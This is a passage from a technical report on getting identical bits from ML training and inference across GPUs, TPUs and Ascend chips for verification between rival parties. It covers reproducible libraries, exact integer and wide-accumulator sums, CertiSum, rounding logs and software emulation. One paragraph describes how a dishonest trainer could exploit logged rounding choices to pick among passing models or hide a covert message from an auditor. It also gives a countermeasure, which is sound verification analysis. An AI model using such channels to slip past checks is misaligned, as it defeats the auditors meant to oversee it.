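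These percentages understate the slowdown most users would see, because PyTorch was also running in FP32, while models normally run in BF16 on tensor cores. When Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B with a later version of RepOps, it ran five to seven times slower than ordinary PyTorch in BF16.

Arun and colleagues report speeds on Nvidia GPUs but not how many outputs matched between them. As evidence of a match, they link to a demonstration with some Llama models on a CPU and a GPU. The later version is meant to return the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs, and both x86 and ARM processors, and Donaghy and colleagues' audit of Open-1B relies on those bits matching. Donaghy and colleagues explain how the audit works but don't give results for each kind of chip or list AMD GPUs, TPUs or Ascend processors as supported.

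Gensyn, the company that develops RepOps, also markets this approach for inference. Ortega, Decker and Boneville write in *Introducing REE* that the company's Reproducible Execution Environment supports more than 40 open models and issues a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. Another party checks the receipt by rerunning the job. On the documentation page *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, Gensyn promises identical bits on any supported hardware. But in its notes on versions 0.7 and 0.8, Gensyn says that more operations on Apple chips now match CPU results byte for byte, which implies that some did not match before and perhaps that some still don't.

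*CertiSum* (2026) criticises the *Verde* version for fixing the order but assuming that all hardware rounds consistently, which is not true of low-precision formats. Arun and colleagues make a similar point. They chose FP32 because its standard-compliant implementations were the most widely available.

### RepDL

RepOps took its approach from Microsoft's RepDL library. Xie, Zhang and Chen designed RepDL to replace PyTorch's operations, with the same names and parameters. It uses correct rounding for basic functions and a fixed order of operations for everything built from them.

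When a calculation has several reasonable orders, RepDL gives each one its own name. Its default sum runs from left to right, and a separate function adds in pairs. The same rule applies to formulas. Batch normalization, which rescales values using their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, can be written in either of these ways:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\cdot w + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\cdot(x-\mu) + b$$

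The two are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently, so a programmer has to choose one by name.

Xie, Zhang and Chen argue that adding from left to right is fast enough when there are more independent sums than processor cores. A layer with $M$ outputs and a batch of $B$ inputs has $B \times M$ sums. Some layers of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 have 802,816 sums for a single image, while an A100 has 6,912 cores. The argument is weaker for a language model generating text. A layer with 4,096 outputs has only 4,096 sums for a single request, so more than a third of the A100's cores would be idle.

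RepDL supports only FP32. Xie, Zhang and Chen say that it gives identical results across different CPUs and GPUs, but their paper names no chips on which they tested this. Their claim is therefore based on RepDL's design, and it's plausible because matching results depend mostly on operations that IEEE 754 fixes. They also give no timings and say only that performance can fall "mildly".

Two parties can't rely on getting the same outputs if one uses RepOps and the other uses RepDL. Both libraries add products from left to right by default, but current RepOps rounds each product before adding it, while RepDL allows fused multiply-adds, so their outputs can differ.

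### ReproFuse

Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse for the linear layers of language models, which multiply their inputs by stored weight matrices. It reads weights in BF16, converts them exactly to FP32 inside the kernel, and adds the products with ordinary fused multiply-adds. To keep the chip busy with small batches, it splits each long sum into consecutive parts. The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, so it is the same on every chip. A rule designed for speed would have chosen 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100 for the same layer, because the chips have different numbers of processors.

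ReproFuse follows four rules. Cooper and colleagues turned them off one at a time and compared the outputs of the three GPUs:

| Rule | Matching outputs on all three GPUs without it | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Use fused multiply-adds, not tensor cores | 0 of 9 matrix multiplications | 2.4 times as long in decode and 5.6 times in prefill, compared with TF32 on tensor cores |
| Never let each GPU pick its own fastest settings | 7 of 9 | 1.4% more time for a typical layer, 21.9% at worst |
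| Add the parts in a fixed order, without atomic additions | 1 of 6 | None; it was slightly faster |
| Split the sum the same way for every batch of up to 64 | 2 of 6 or fewer | 5–25% for batches of up to 16 on the A100 and H100 |

With all four rules on, every matrix multiplication matched. Cooper and colleagues also separately tested seven matrix multiplications, which again produced identical bits on all three GPUs. None of the seven matched on all three when run in FP32 with Nvidia's standard library.

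The first rule is easy to break by accident. Cooper and colleagues had turned TF32 off in PyTorch, but that setting doesn't affect kernels written in Triton. Unless they specified the precision for each operation, Triton used the tensor cores without warning.

The fourth rule also has a limit, because ReproFuse switches to its prefill settings at a batch size of 65 and the output changes. A prover and verifier would therefore both have to use batch sizes below 65, or both use 65 or more.

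In whole-model tests with three models and four sets of questions, ordinary BF16 produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for 31–100% of questions. With ReproFuse, the text was identical on all three GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the text differed for one question because two tokens were nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to attention, which ReproFuse leaves to the inference program.

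The underlying scores matched much less often. Between the A100 and L40S, the gap between the top two scores had identical bits at 98.4% of positions. When one of the two GPUs was an H100, the figure was 9.6%. For those pairs, a verifier comparing logits would see a mismatch at nearly every position, even though the text would almost always match. ReproFuse makes the linear layers bitwise reproducible, but making the whole model reproducible also requires fixing the order of additions in attention.

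A simpler alternative is to use more precision without fixing the order of additions. LayerCast, an earlier system, computes in FP32 with Nvidia's library, and in the same tests its text differed on at most 0.51% of questions. More precision can't guarantee identical text, because some candidate tokens will always be nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of changed tokens falls roughly in proportion to the size of the rounding differences, so ten times more precision means about ten times fewer changes.

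Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) handled the remaining cases where chips could round differently by computing in FP64, rounding to FP32 and recording which way the first party rounded. According to Arun and colleagues, this record takes up 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also relies on hardware differences never reaching the FP32 bits before rounding.

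ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads half as much weight data. For batches of 32, the cheaper L40S matched or beat the H100 on four of five layers in one model, because it has more FP32 capacity outside the tensor cores. A verifier using this method might therefore do better with cheaper chips.

All of these tests used Nvidia hardware. Cooper and colleagues argue that the method should work on any chip with correct FP32 fused multiply-adds, but they call testing it across vendors an open problem.

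### Moving a library to Ascend or TPU

The papers on RepOps, RepDL and ReproFuse don't report running them on an Ascend processor or a TPU. An engineer who wanted to do so would first have to check that the chip's general-purpose circuits use round-to-nearest for FP32 additions, multiplications and, if the parties use them, fused multiply-adds, and that they treat subnormals in a way the other side can copy. This check matters especially for the Ascend 910A, because its matrix unit has no full FP32 mode and those circuits would have to do all of the matrix work.

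The engineer would then rewrite the kernels in a language that gives control over the order of additions. Yang and colleagues name Pallas as the equivalent of Triton for TPUs. The compiler options and math functions would have to match the settings agreed for the other chip, and the engineer would need to test each operation against a reference version on a CPU. Gensyn's gradual progress on Apple chips suggests this could take several releases.

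The speed is hard to predict and depends on the chip's FP32 capacity outside its matrix unit. A chip with little of this capacity could slow down by more than the H100's factor of 20.

AMD looks like an easier next step because ReproFuse is written in Triton, which already compiles for AMD GPUs. In LoicReynier's informal tests, an AMD MI250X also matched Nvidia GPUs on individual math functions.

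### Whether a rival can inspect the code

A state is unlikely to trust a rival's library without reading the source code. Microsoft publishes RepDL's source code, and Cooper and colleagues link to ReproFuse's. RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary, is harder to inspect because Gensyn releases the source of its development kit but supplies the operations only as a compiled program.

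The two sides don't have to run the same code. Each can write its own kernels from a shared specification, and if their outputs match, neither has to trust the other's software. For RepOps, that specification would have to cover every operation, but *Verde* sets out the loop only for matrix multiplication.

Reading the source code also isn't enough to confirm that the compiled kernel follows the agreed order. Yang and colleagues wrote two programs, one for Nvidia and one for AMD, that reconstruct the dependence tree from a kernel's assembly code. In tests on 51,152 compiled Nvidia kernels and 4,500 AMD ones, the programs never marked two kernels as equivalent when their outputs differed, but they sometimes missed kernels that did match. They also don't cover the last step on Nvidia chips, in which Nvidia's own software turns assembly into machine code. Yang and colleagues warn that this software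 may regroup additions, and that a driver update could change the result.

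## Making the order of additions irrelevant

If every order of additions gives the same total, a kernel can use whichever order is fastest, and a driver update that regroups the additions doesn't change the result. Order matters only because chips round along the way. They can avoid this by adding integers, or by holding a floating-point sum in a register wide enough to keep every bit and rounding once at the end. A third method still rounds, but with so much extra precision that the differences usually disappear when the chip converts the result to a shorter format. To give identical bits every time, this method needs extra information from the prover.

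### Adding 8-bit integers

An INT8 matrix unit multiplies pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. Nothing rounds. Integer addition is associative unless it overflows, as Johnson (2018), in *Rethinking floating point for deep learning*, notes. The largest possible product is $(-128)\times(-128) = 2^{14}$, and a signed 32-bit accumulator can hold totals up to $2^{31}-1$. Since

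$$131{,}071 \times 2^{14} = 2^{31} - 2^{14} = 2{,}147{,}467{,}264$$

any sum of up to 131,071 products fits, whatever the inputs. One more product of the maximum size would bring the total to $2^{31}$, which is too large by one.

The longest sums in ResNet-50 have 4,608 products, according to Johnson, and those in a language model's forward pass usually have thousands or tens of thousands. Training involves longer sums because the gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a batch. With a million tokens, that sum could overflow in the worst case. A kernel can prevent this by moving the total into a 64-bit integer at least once every 131,071 products.

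If both accumulators wrap around on overflow, from the largest positive number to the most negative one, their totals still match whatever the order of additions, though they may be wrong. The order matters if a chip instead saturates, holding the total at the maximum. Starting from $2^{31}-1$, adding 1 and then subtracting 1 gives $2^{31}-2$ on such a chip, while subtracting first gives $2^{31}-1$.

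Integer units also have no alignment window or rounding rule, the two main causes of the differences between Nvidia's and AMD's floating-point units. This is especially useful for TPUs and Ascend processors, because engineers don't need to reverse-engineer the matrix unit. They only need to confirm that its accumulator holds 32 bits, for example by taking the dot product of two vectors of 131,071 entries, all −128, and checking that the result is 2,147,467,264.

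### The steps that stay in floating point

A quantized layer stores its inputs and weights as integers $q$ with scale factors $s$, and computes

$$y = s_x\, s_w \sum_{k} q_{x,k}\, q_{w,k}$$

Only the sum is integer arithmetic. The two sides still have to agree on the steps around it:

| Step | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Choosing a scale | Which numbers share it, and how to compute it (often the largest magnitude divided by 127) |
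| Converting values to integers | How to round ties, and what to do with values out of range |
| Converting the total to FP32 | The rounding rule, since totals above $2^{24}$ may not fit exactly |
| Applying the scales | The order of the two multiplications |
| RMSNorm and softmax | The order of their sums, and the agreed versions of their elementwise functions |

Finding the largest magnitude involves no rounding, so each chip can search in any order.

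Many formats give each block of, say, 128 weights its own scale. Each block's total is then an exact integer, but the kernel has to multiply it by a scale and add it to the other blocks' totals in floating point. The order of additions therefore matters again, though for 32 additions instead of 4,096. Scales that are powers of two avoid most of this problem, because multiplying by them only shifts the bits.

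To make the order of additions irrelevant, a model needs integer inputs as well as integer weights. The GPTQ and AWQ kernels in Cankaya's tests store weights as integers but multiply in floating point, so their sums still depend on the order. Using integers for both can reduce accuracy. Johnson cites two earlier INT8 versions of image-recognition networks that lost 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. The prover also has to use integer arithmetic in the original run, as Donaghy and colleagues did for part of Open-1B's training, because an INT8 rerun can't reproduce the bits of a model that ran in BF16.

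### Falling INT8 speed on Nvidia chips

Nvidia cut INT8 performance sharply between its B200 and B300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists these peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | B200 (Blackwell) | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| INT8 | 4,500 | 319 |
| BF16 | 2,250 | 5,000 |
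| FP64 | 40 | 1.39 |

The increases for FP8 and BF16 are probably overstated, because chip makers sometimes double their figures to count multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. But this doubling doesn't explain a 14-fold fall in INT8. Nvidia's material is consistent with the cut. The company describes the chip's tensor cores as optimized for FP8, FP6 and its four-bit format, NVFP4, and its *DGX B300* specification page gives speeds for FP4 and FP8 but not INT8.

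AMD's, Google's and Huawei's matrix units have also supported INT8. But the B300 shows that a vendor can remove most of a format's speed in one generation, so before two states base a long-lasting agreement on INT8, they should check how well the chips each expects to buy support it.

A B300 can probably do the same sums in its faster BF16 unit. BF16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly. If the inputs are whole numbers between −127 and 127, the sum of 1,024 products is at most 16,516,096 in magnitude. This is below $2^{24}$, so FP32 can hold every partial sum exactly. A kernel could therefore split a sum of 4,096 products into four parts, start each part at zero and add the four totals as integers. According to published models, Nvidia's and AMD's 16-bit units keep enough bits to add such numbers without loss, but those models don't cover the B300, so the method would need testing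 there. *CertiSum* cites a similar substitution called AWE, which computes exact INT8 matrix products on FP4 units.

### Registers wide enough for every bit

Floating-point sums can be exact too. A Kulisch accumulator is a fixed-point register wide enough to hold both the largest and the smallest possible product of two numbers in a given format. The chip shifts each product into place and adds it to the register. Adding $2^{24}$, 1 and 1 this way gives 16,777,218 in any order. The chip rounds only when the sum is complete, so two chips that use the same rounding rule return the same bits.

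The width depends on the format's range. In FP8's E4M3 variant, the smallest positive number is $2^{-9}$ and the largest is 448, just under $2^9$. Every product is therefore a multiple of $2^{-18}$ and smaller than $2^{18}$, which takes 36 bits. A sum of 4,096 products needs 12 more bits for carries and one for the sign. The same calculation for other formats gives these widths:

| Format | Smallest positive number | Largest number is below | Bits for a sum of 4,096 products |
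|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | $2^{-9}$ | $2^{9}$ | 49 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | $2^{-16}$ | $2^{16}$ | 77 |
| FP16 | $2^{-24}$ | $2^{16}$ | 93 |
| BF16 | $2^{-133}$ | $2^{128}$ | 535 |
| FP32 | $2^{-149}$ | $2^{128}$ | 567 |
| FP64 | $2^{-1074}$ | $2^{1024}$ | 4,209 |

Yang and colleagues give 4,288 bits for FP64, which leaves room for far longer sums. For E4M3, a 64-bit integer can hold the exact sum of 134 million products. Any chip with 64-bit integer arithmetic could therefore compute exact FP8 sums, but only outside its matrix unit and much more slowly.

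Dedicated hardware for short formats need not use more power than ordinary integer hardware. Johnson designed a circuit for an 8-bit format that stores numbers as logarithms and adds their products in a 38-bit exact accumulator. In a simulated 28-nanometre chip, the circuit used 4% less power than an INT8 multiplier with a 32-bit accumulator and took up 12% more area. A 32 × 32 array of these circuits used about 13% less power than its INT8 equivalent and took up 31% more area. The sums are exact, but the circuit approximates each product with a small table, so two vendors would need the same table to get identical results.

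The data-centre chips compared here don't have such accumulators, and software versions are slow. *CertiSum* cites an exact FP64 matrix multiplication that took up to 16 times as long as an ordinary one.

### Splitting numbers into integer pieces

The Ozaki scheme gets high precision from low-precision matrix units by splitting each number into pieces. It works like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with hardware that handles only two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

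$$1234 \times 5678 = (12\times56)\cdot 10^4 + (12\times78 + 34\times56)\cdot 10^2 + 34\times78 = 7{,}006{,}652$$

To multiply two matrices, the kernel splits each into several INT8 matrices, multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other, and adds the products after shifting each by the appropriate amount. Each product is exact as long as the 32-bit accumulator doesn't overflow.

An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and an INT8 piece holds seven plus a sign, so four pieces are enough if all the numbers in a row have similar sizes. Multiplying two matrices then takes 16 integer matrix multiplications instead of one. Numbers much smaller than the largest in their row have their leading bits further to the right, so keeping all their bits takes more pieces. A fifth piece raises the count to 25. According to Yang and colleagues, the Ozaki scheme and wide accumulators both take several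 times as much work as ordinary arithmetic.

Programs that use the scheme for accuracy often use as few pieces as they can to save time, which can undo the reproducibility. *CertiSum* points out that ADP, a recent version for FP64, chooses the number of pieces from the data in each call, so dividing a sum differently can change the result. To get identical results, two parties would have to agree on the number of pieces or use enough to lose nothing. They would also have to add the shifted results exactly or in an agreed order.

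### CertiSum: checking whether a sum was already exact

Exact methods take a lot of computation because they are designed to handle the worst case in every sum. *CertiSum*, by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Nvidia, describes a training system that first checks whether the ordinary matrix unit rounded. The unit usually didn't round for one four-bit format.

The format, MXFP4, stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a power-of-two scale. Each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times the scale. In units of half the scale, these are whole numbers between −12 and 12. A sum of products can therefore be written as

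$$s = \lambda \sum_{k} a_k b_k$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are whole numbers and $\lambda$ is a power of two. If

$$T = \sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

then every partial sum, in every possible order, is a whole number of units that fits in FP32's 24 significant bits. The method uses absolute values because large positive and negative products could cancel in the final total after an earlier partial sum had already lost bits. It also checks that $\lambda$ isn't so small or large that the sum would leave FP32's normal range.

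If every block has the same scale, 4,096 products add up to at most $4096 \times 144 = 589{,}824$ units, well under the 24-bit limit of 16,777,216. The unit comes from the smallest scale in each row, so if the scales in one row vary by a factor of 64, the worst case rises to 37.7 million and the sum might round. But in 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B on web text, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs stayed within the limit.

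Calculating $T$ for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum starts with a rougher test. While converting each row to MXFP4, it records the sum of the magnitudes $L$, the largest magnitude $M$ and the sum of squares $Q$. For any pair of rows,

$$T \le L_a M_b, \qquad T \le L_b M_a, \qquad T \le \sqrt{Q_a}\,\sqrt{Q_b}$$

Suppose the rows are (12, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 12). The three limits are 180, 180 and 147, so CertiSum uses the smallest, 147, while the true $T$ is 26. This is an overestimate, but the test takes the same few operations whether the row has four numbers or 4,096. If the test fails, CertiSum applies the same limits to each block of 32 and adds the block limits. If that fails too, it repeats the matrix multiplication with all the minus signs removed, which gives $T$ almost exactly. Outputs that fail every test might have been rounded,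 so CertiSum recomputes them in shorter pieces, in FP64 or in a long integer made of 18 32-bit parts.

When several processors split one sum, they also have to combine their partial totals without rounding. CertiSum does this in 32-bit integers if the magnitudes add up to less than $2^{31}$ units, or in FP64 if they add up to less than $2^{53}$. It assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the full matrix, so dividing the matrix differently among processors doesn't change the scales.

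Attention needed a new design because each rescaling in the usual method can round the result. CertiSum instead gives each token a fixed reference, which is the larger of two scales, one from the first block of scores and one from the block that contains the token. The reference stays the same however the kernel divides or orders the blocks. CertiSum then computes the sums in the softmax's numerator and denominator exactly and rounds only their quotient.

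The remaining steps use shared tables, correctly rounded functions and explicit rounding. One of them converts the attention weights to four-bit numbers, so the two chips' exponentials only have to fall on the same side of each boundary between four-bit values, not match in every bit. The Nvidia version compares each score with fixed thresholds. The AMD version uses the chip's own exponential instruction, and the researchers checked that it gives the same four-bit values for every input that can occur.

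### CertiSum on AMD and Nvidia

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, starting from the same published weights and using 4,096 tokens per step. They did separate runs on web text and source code, with one GPU and with four. The losses matched bit for bit at every step, as did fingerprints of the numbers computed in each step and of the final weights and optimizer state. With the vendors' own matrix libraries, the losses differed between the chips starting at the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest was 20%.

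This is strong evidence that an AMD chip and an Nvidia chip can produce identical bits throughout training, including the backward pass, although the test was short, at about 820,000 tokens per run. The proof also assumes that the matrix unit keeps at least 24 significant bits when it lines up products, which the researchers say engineers should check on each chip. An H100's FP8 unit would fail because it keeps only 13 fractional bits. Khattak and colleagues had no access to CDNA 4, the MI350X's generation, so the matching runs are the main evidence that the MI350X passes.

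The researchers measured speed only on AMD GPUs. The table shows the results on a single MI350X, where the third column compares CertiSum with a version of the same program that doesn't guarantee exact sums:

| Model | Sequences × tokens per step | Time compared with non-exact MXFP4 | Time compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 × 4,096 | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 × 16,384 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
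| Qwen3-8B | 1 × 4,096 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 4,096 | 1.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 × 16,384 | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 × 4,096 | 1.40 | 0.89 |

Across all models and divisions of work among GPUs, the extra time was 11.8–60.5% for larger inputs and 15.4–77.3% for smaller ones. Training was often still faster than in BF16, because four-bit arithmetic is much faster. Most of the extra time probably comes from attention and weight gradients. Their sums rarely pass the tests, so CertiSum sends them straight to slower exact kernels, which handle 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step. The extra time also depends on the data. Switching from web text to code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16–22%, but changed the other two programs' step times by less than 0.5%.

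*CertiSum* doesn't cover TPUs or Ascend processors. In principle, the method doesn't need a chip that supports MXFP4, because its results are defined by whole numbers no larger than 12. An INT8 unit could multiply them exactly, one block at a time, and ordinary integer instructions could shift and add the block totals. An Ascend processor could then match a GB200 even if nobody knew how the Ascend's Cube unit rounds floating-point sums. Nobody has reported trying this, and it would probably be much slower than a native MXFP4 unit.

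The same approach could work for NVFP4 and the six-bit format MXFP6 with new tests and kernels. Eight-bit floating-point formats would pass the tests less often and need more exact computation.

### More precision makes a match likely

LayerCast is a less computationally demanding method that increases precision without controlling the order of additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues designed it after measuring how much a model's answers change between servers (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on L40S and A100 GPUs, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so every run should have given the same text. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere across the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

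In one BF16 example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model output "have" instead, and the rest of the answer changed.

Yuan and colleagues report that full FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

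But the numbers behind the matching text still differ. When Cooper and colleagues ran their seven test multiplications through LayerCast's method, the A100 and L40S gave different results on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. In each of these cases, 88–99% of the output numbers differed. Where two GPUs' results matched, both had happened to run the same kernel. A verifier could use LayerCast to compare text approximately, but not to compare fingerprints of logits.

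### Why rounding afterwards doesn't finish the job

Computing in FP64 and then rounding each result to FP32 usually gives identical outputs on different chips, since their FP64 results differ only in the last few bits. But, as with rounding FP32 sums to BF16, two results occasionally fall on opposite sides of a midpoint and round to different FP32 values.

The midpoint between the adjacent FP32 numbers 1 and $1+2^{-23}$ is $1+2^{-24}$. Suppose one chip calculates $1 + 2^{-24} - 2^{-50}$ and the other $1 + 2^{-24} + 2^{-50}$. The first result rounds to 1 and the second to $1+2^{-23}$, so rounding makes the difference 67 million times larger. Two results this close together have only about a one in 67 million chance of rounding to different numbers, but a training step rounds hundreds of millions of numbers, so the chance of at least one mismatch is not small.

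In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this by having the trainer compute each layer in FP64, round the outputs to FP32 and log which way each was rounded. An auditor who repeats the training on another GPU follows the log whenever their own rounding would have gone the other way.

The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding direction. If the trainer's value is just below an FP32 number and the auditor's is just above it, the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down, and both get that number. If the auditor copied "up", it would get the next FP32 number instead. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a value is far enough from the nearest FP32 number, and writes "ignore" otherwise.

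Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). The final weights matched exactly for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. Without the log, the models diverged even with rounding from FP64 to FP32.

The log is much larger than it needs to be. For ResNet-50, it had roughly 450 million entries per step, of which the auditor used about 25. After compression it was 96 megabytes per step, so the log for 100 passes through the training data would be about 7.5 terabytes. GPT-2 needed 18–20 megabytes per step. Srivastava and colleagues measured the 18-megabyte figure on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, although Arun and colleagues attribute it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. A larger model would probably need a larger log.

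Rounding to fewer bits makes midpoints rarer. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped five or six more bits, the auditor needed no corrections in the steps they measured, and the models performed about as well. A longer run might still need some corrections.

Logging made training take 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor. These figures probably leave out most of the extra time that FP64 itself takes, since these GPUs run it far more slowly than FP32. The B300 runs FP64 about 29 times more slowly than the B200, so the method has become less attractive on newer Nvidia hardware.

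A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions and, with $n$ values near midpoints, pick any of $2^n$ slightly different models that would all pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. A rival state could also use those choices to hide a message, at up to 25 bits per step in the ResNet-50 example. An auditor should at least reject any logged direction if the value it computed itself isn't close to a midpoint, because otherwise the trainer could alter far more than 25 values.

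### Compressed images and 3D scans

Data compression has the same problem, and users notice it immediately. In some systems, a neural network predicts how likely each possible next value is, and the encoder gives likely values shorter codes. The decoder runs the same network to work out what the codes mean. If its predictions differ even slightly from the encoder's, it can misread one value, which changes the next prediction and can cause further misreadings.

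Pang, Lodhi and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression* that an H100 failed to decode a 3D scan encoded on an A100. They warn that a single wrong bit can crash the decoder. Ballé and colleagues (2018) had earlier addressed this by running the network in integers. Pang and colleagues wanted a method that works with existing floating-point networks. Their method resembles the rounding log but records much less.

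The encoder rounds each prediction to a coarse grid and flags the few values that lie very close to a boundary. Suppose the grid divides probabilities into steps of 0.004, and the encoder calculates 0.3999998 while the decoder calculates 0.4000003. Without a flag, the encoder would round to the middle of the lower step, 0.398, and the decoder to the middle of the upper one, 0.402. Because the encoder's value is within a set tolerance of the boundary, the encoder adds a flag. Both sides then use the boundary itself, 0.4, so the flag doesn't need to indicate which way to round.

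With a tolerance of one in a million, this made compressed scans 1.7–2.8% larger. A tolerance ten times wider made them 9–15% larger, because the encoder had to flag more values. The largest difference Pang and colleagues saw between the A100 and H100 was about half a millionth. They measured this limit but did not prove it, and a single larger difference could still break the decoder. They name only Nvidia GPUs, so another vendor's chip might need a wider tolerance.

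## Reproducing one vendor's arithmetic in software

Emulation lets a prover keep its vendor's fastest kernels, which it would usually have to give up if it agreed to a fixed order of additions or to exact sums. The verifier uses software on its own hardware to compute every bit that the prover's chip should have returned, including the rounding errors. This is slow, but the verifier only has to repeat a small random sample of the work. Because the check doesn't use the prover's type of chip, a backdoor in that chip can't make a false claim look true.

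### Emulating a forward pass

Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that runs entirely on a CPU. It predicts the intermediate results that Qwen 3 4B produces on several Nvidia GPUs.

The software's innermost part models the tensor core. It lines up, truncates and adds each block of products as the chip does, using measurements by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues. Cankaya made separate profiles of window width and block size for Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell.

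Cankaya ran the chip's own instructions for approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots on every possible input and stored the outputs in tables. The table for powers of two is 4 gigabytes, or one byte for each of the 4.3 billion FP32 inputs. A full FP32 output takes four bytes, so the table presumably stores only each output's difference from a standard result. Once the tables exist, the verifier no longer needs a GPU.

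The emulator also has to add the blocks in the same order as the kernel, because the running sum affects which bits of the next block the chip keeps. Suppose an A100 processes two blocks, one with a single product of 1 and the other with eight products of $2^{-25}$. If the 1 comes first, the chip drops all eight small products and returns 1. If the small products come first, they add up to $2^{-22}$, which is large enough to keep when the 1 is added, and the chip returns $1+2^{-22}$. The emulator also has to match the order of the sum in RMSNorm, which PyTorch splits across threads in a pattern that changes between versions.

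Cankaya first emulated kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library for matrix multiplication. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source and picks a kernel based on the matrix sizes. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these choices, so the emulator looks up the kernel in a catalogue built by querying cuBLAS for its choice at each size. Building the catalogue takes minutes for one model on one type of GPU, and hundreds of thousands of sizes fit in a few megabytes. The emulator then assigns each kernel one of four orders of addition.

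Finally, the emulator copies changes that Nvidia's compiler makes to the code. In RMSNorm, the compiler replaces division by the list's length with multiplication by the reciprocal. The length is 2,560 in Qwen 3 4B, and 1/2,560 has no exact binary form, so the two calculations can round differently. In attention, the kernel rescales its running total of exponentials and then adds the next one. The compiler fuses these two steps into one instruction that rounds only once.

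The emulator imitates the fused instruction by calculating in FP64 and rounding to FP32. FP64 holds the product of two FP32 numbers exactly, but the addition can round once in FP64 and again in FP32. In very rare cases, this double rounding would make the last bit differ from the chip's, although no such case appeared in the tests.

### Results and limits

Each of Qwen 3 4B's 36 blocks has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part passes each token's list of numbers through three matrix multiplications. Cankaya compared the emulator with real GPUs at several points inside both parts.

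| Part of the model | GPU | Kernels | Prompt length (tokens) | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | CUTLASS | 100 to 8,000 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | A100, L40S | cuBLAS | 100 to 4,000 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | H100 | cuBLAS | 250 to 4,000 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | H100 | cuBLAS | 100 | 37.9% in one matrix multiplication |
| Attention | A100 | CUTLASS and cuBLAS | 4,000 | 0 of 71 million |
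| Whole model | A100 | | 32 and 250 | 0 |

The choice of kernel affects the results. On an L40 with 256 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS differed in 71% of the values in the last feed-forward multiplication. The H100 failure has a similar cause. For short prompts, cuBLAS sometimes uses kernels from a proprietary family called nvjet, whose order of additions the emulator doesn't model.

This is good evidence that software can reproduce everything an Nvidia GPU does in a forward pass, but the tests are narrow. They cover attention on only one type of GPU and the whole model only on short prompts. They also process each prompt all at once, so they don't show that the emulator can reproduce decode.

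Most frontier models use a mixture of experts, which the emulator doesn't support. Cankaya inspected the code for one of Qwen's mixture-of-experts models and argues that emulating it would require no new kind of arithmetic. A small matrix multiplication and a softmax select the experts, each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network, and the program adds their outputs in a fixed order. His argument seems plausible but is untested. The emulator doesn't cover training either, and some training kernels use atomic additions, whose order no emulator can predict.

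### Hawkeye

Hawkeye, the simulator by Badash and colleagues, covers only matrix multiplication, where it matched the chips on every test. To find the order of additions, the researchers set a group of terms to large numbers that cancel and compare the chip's output with its output when those terms are zero. If the outputs match, the chip adds that group together before adding any other term to it.

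Badash and colleagues say that the verifier only needs to know which GPU the prover used. That is enough for a single matrix instruction but not for a whole kernel, as one of their own examples suggests. They report that an L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020 for

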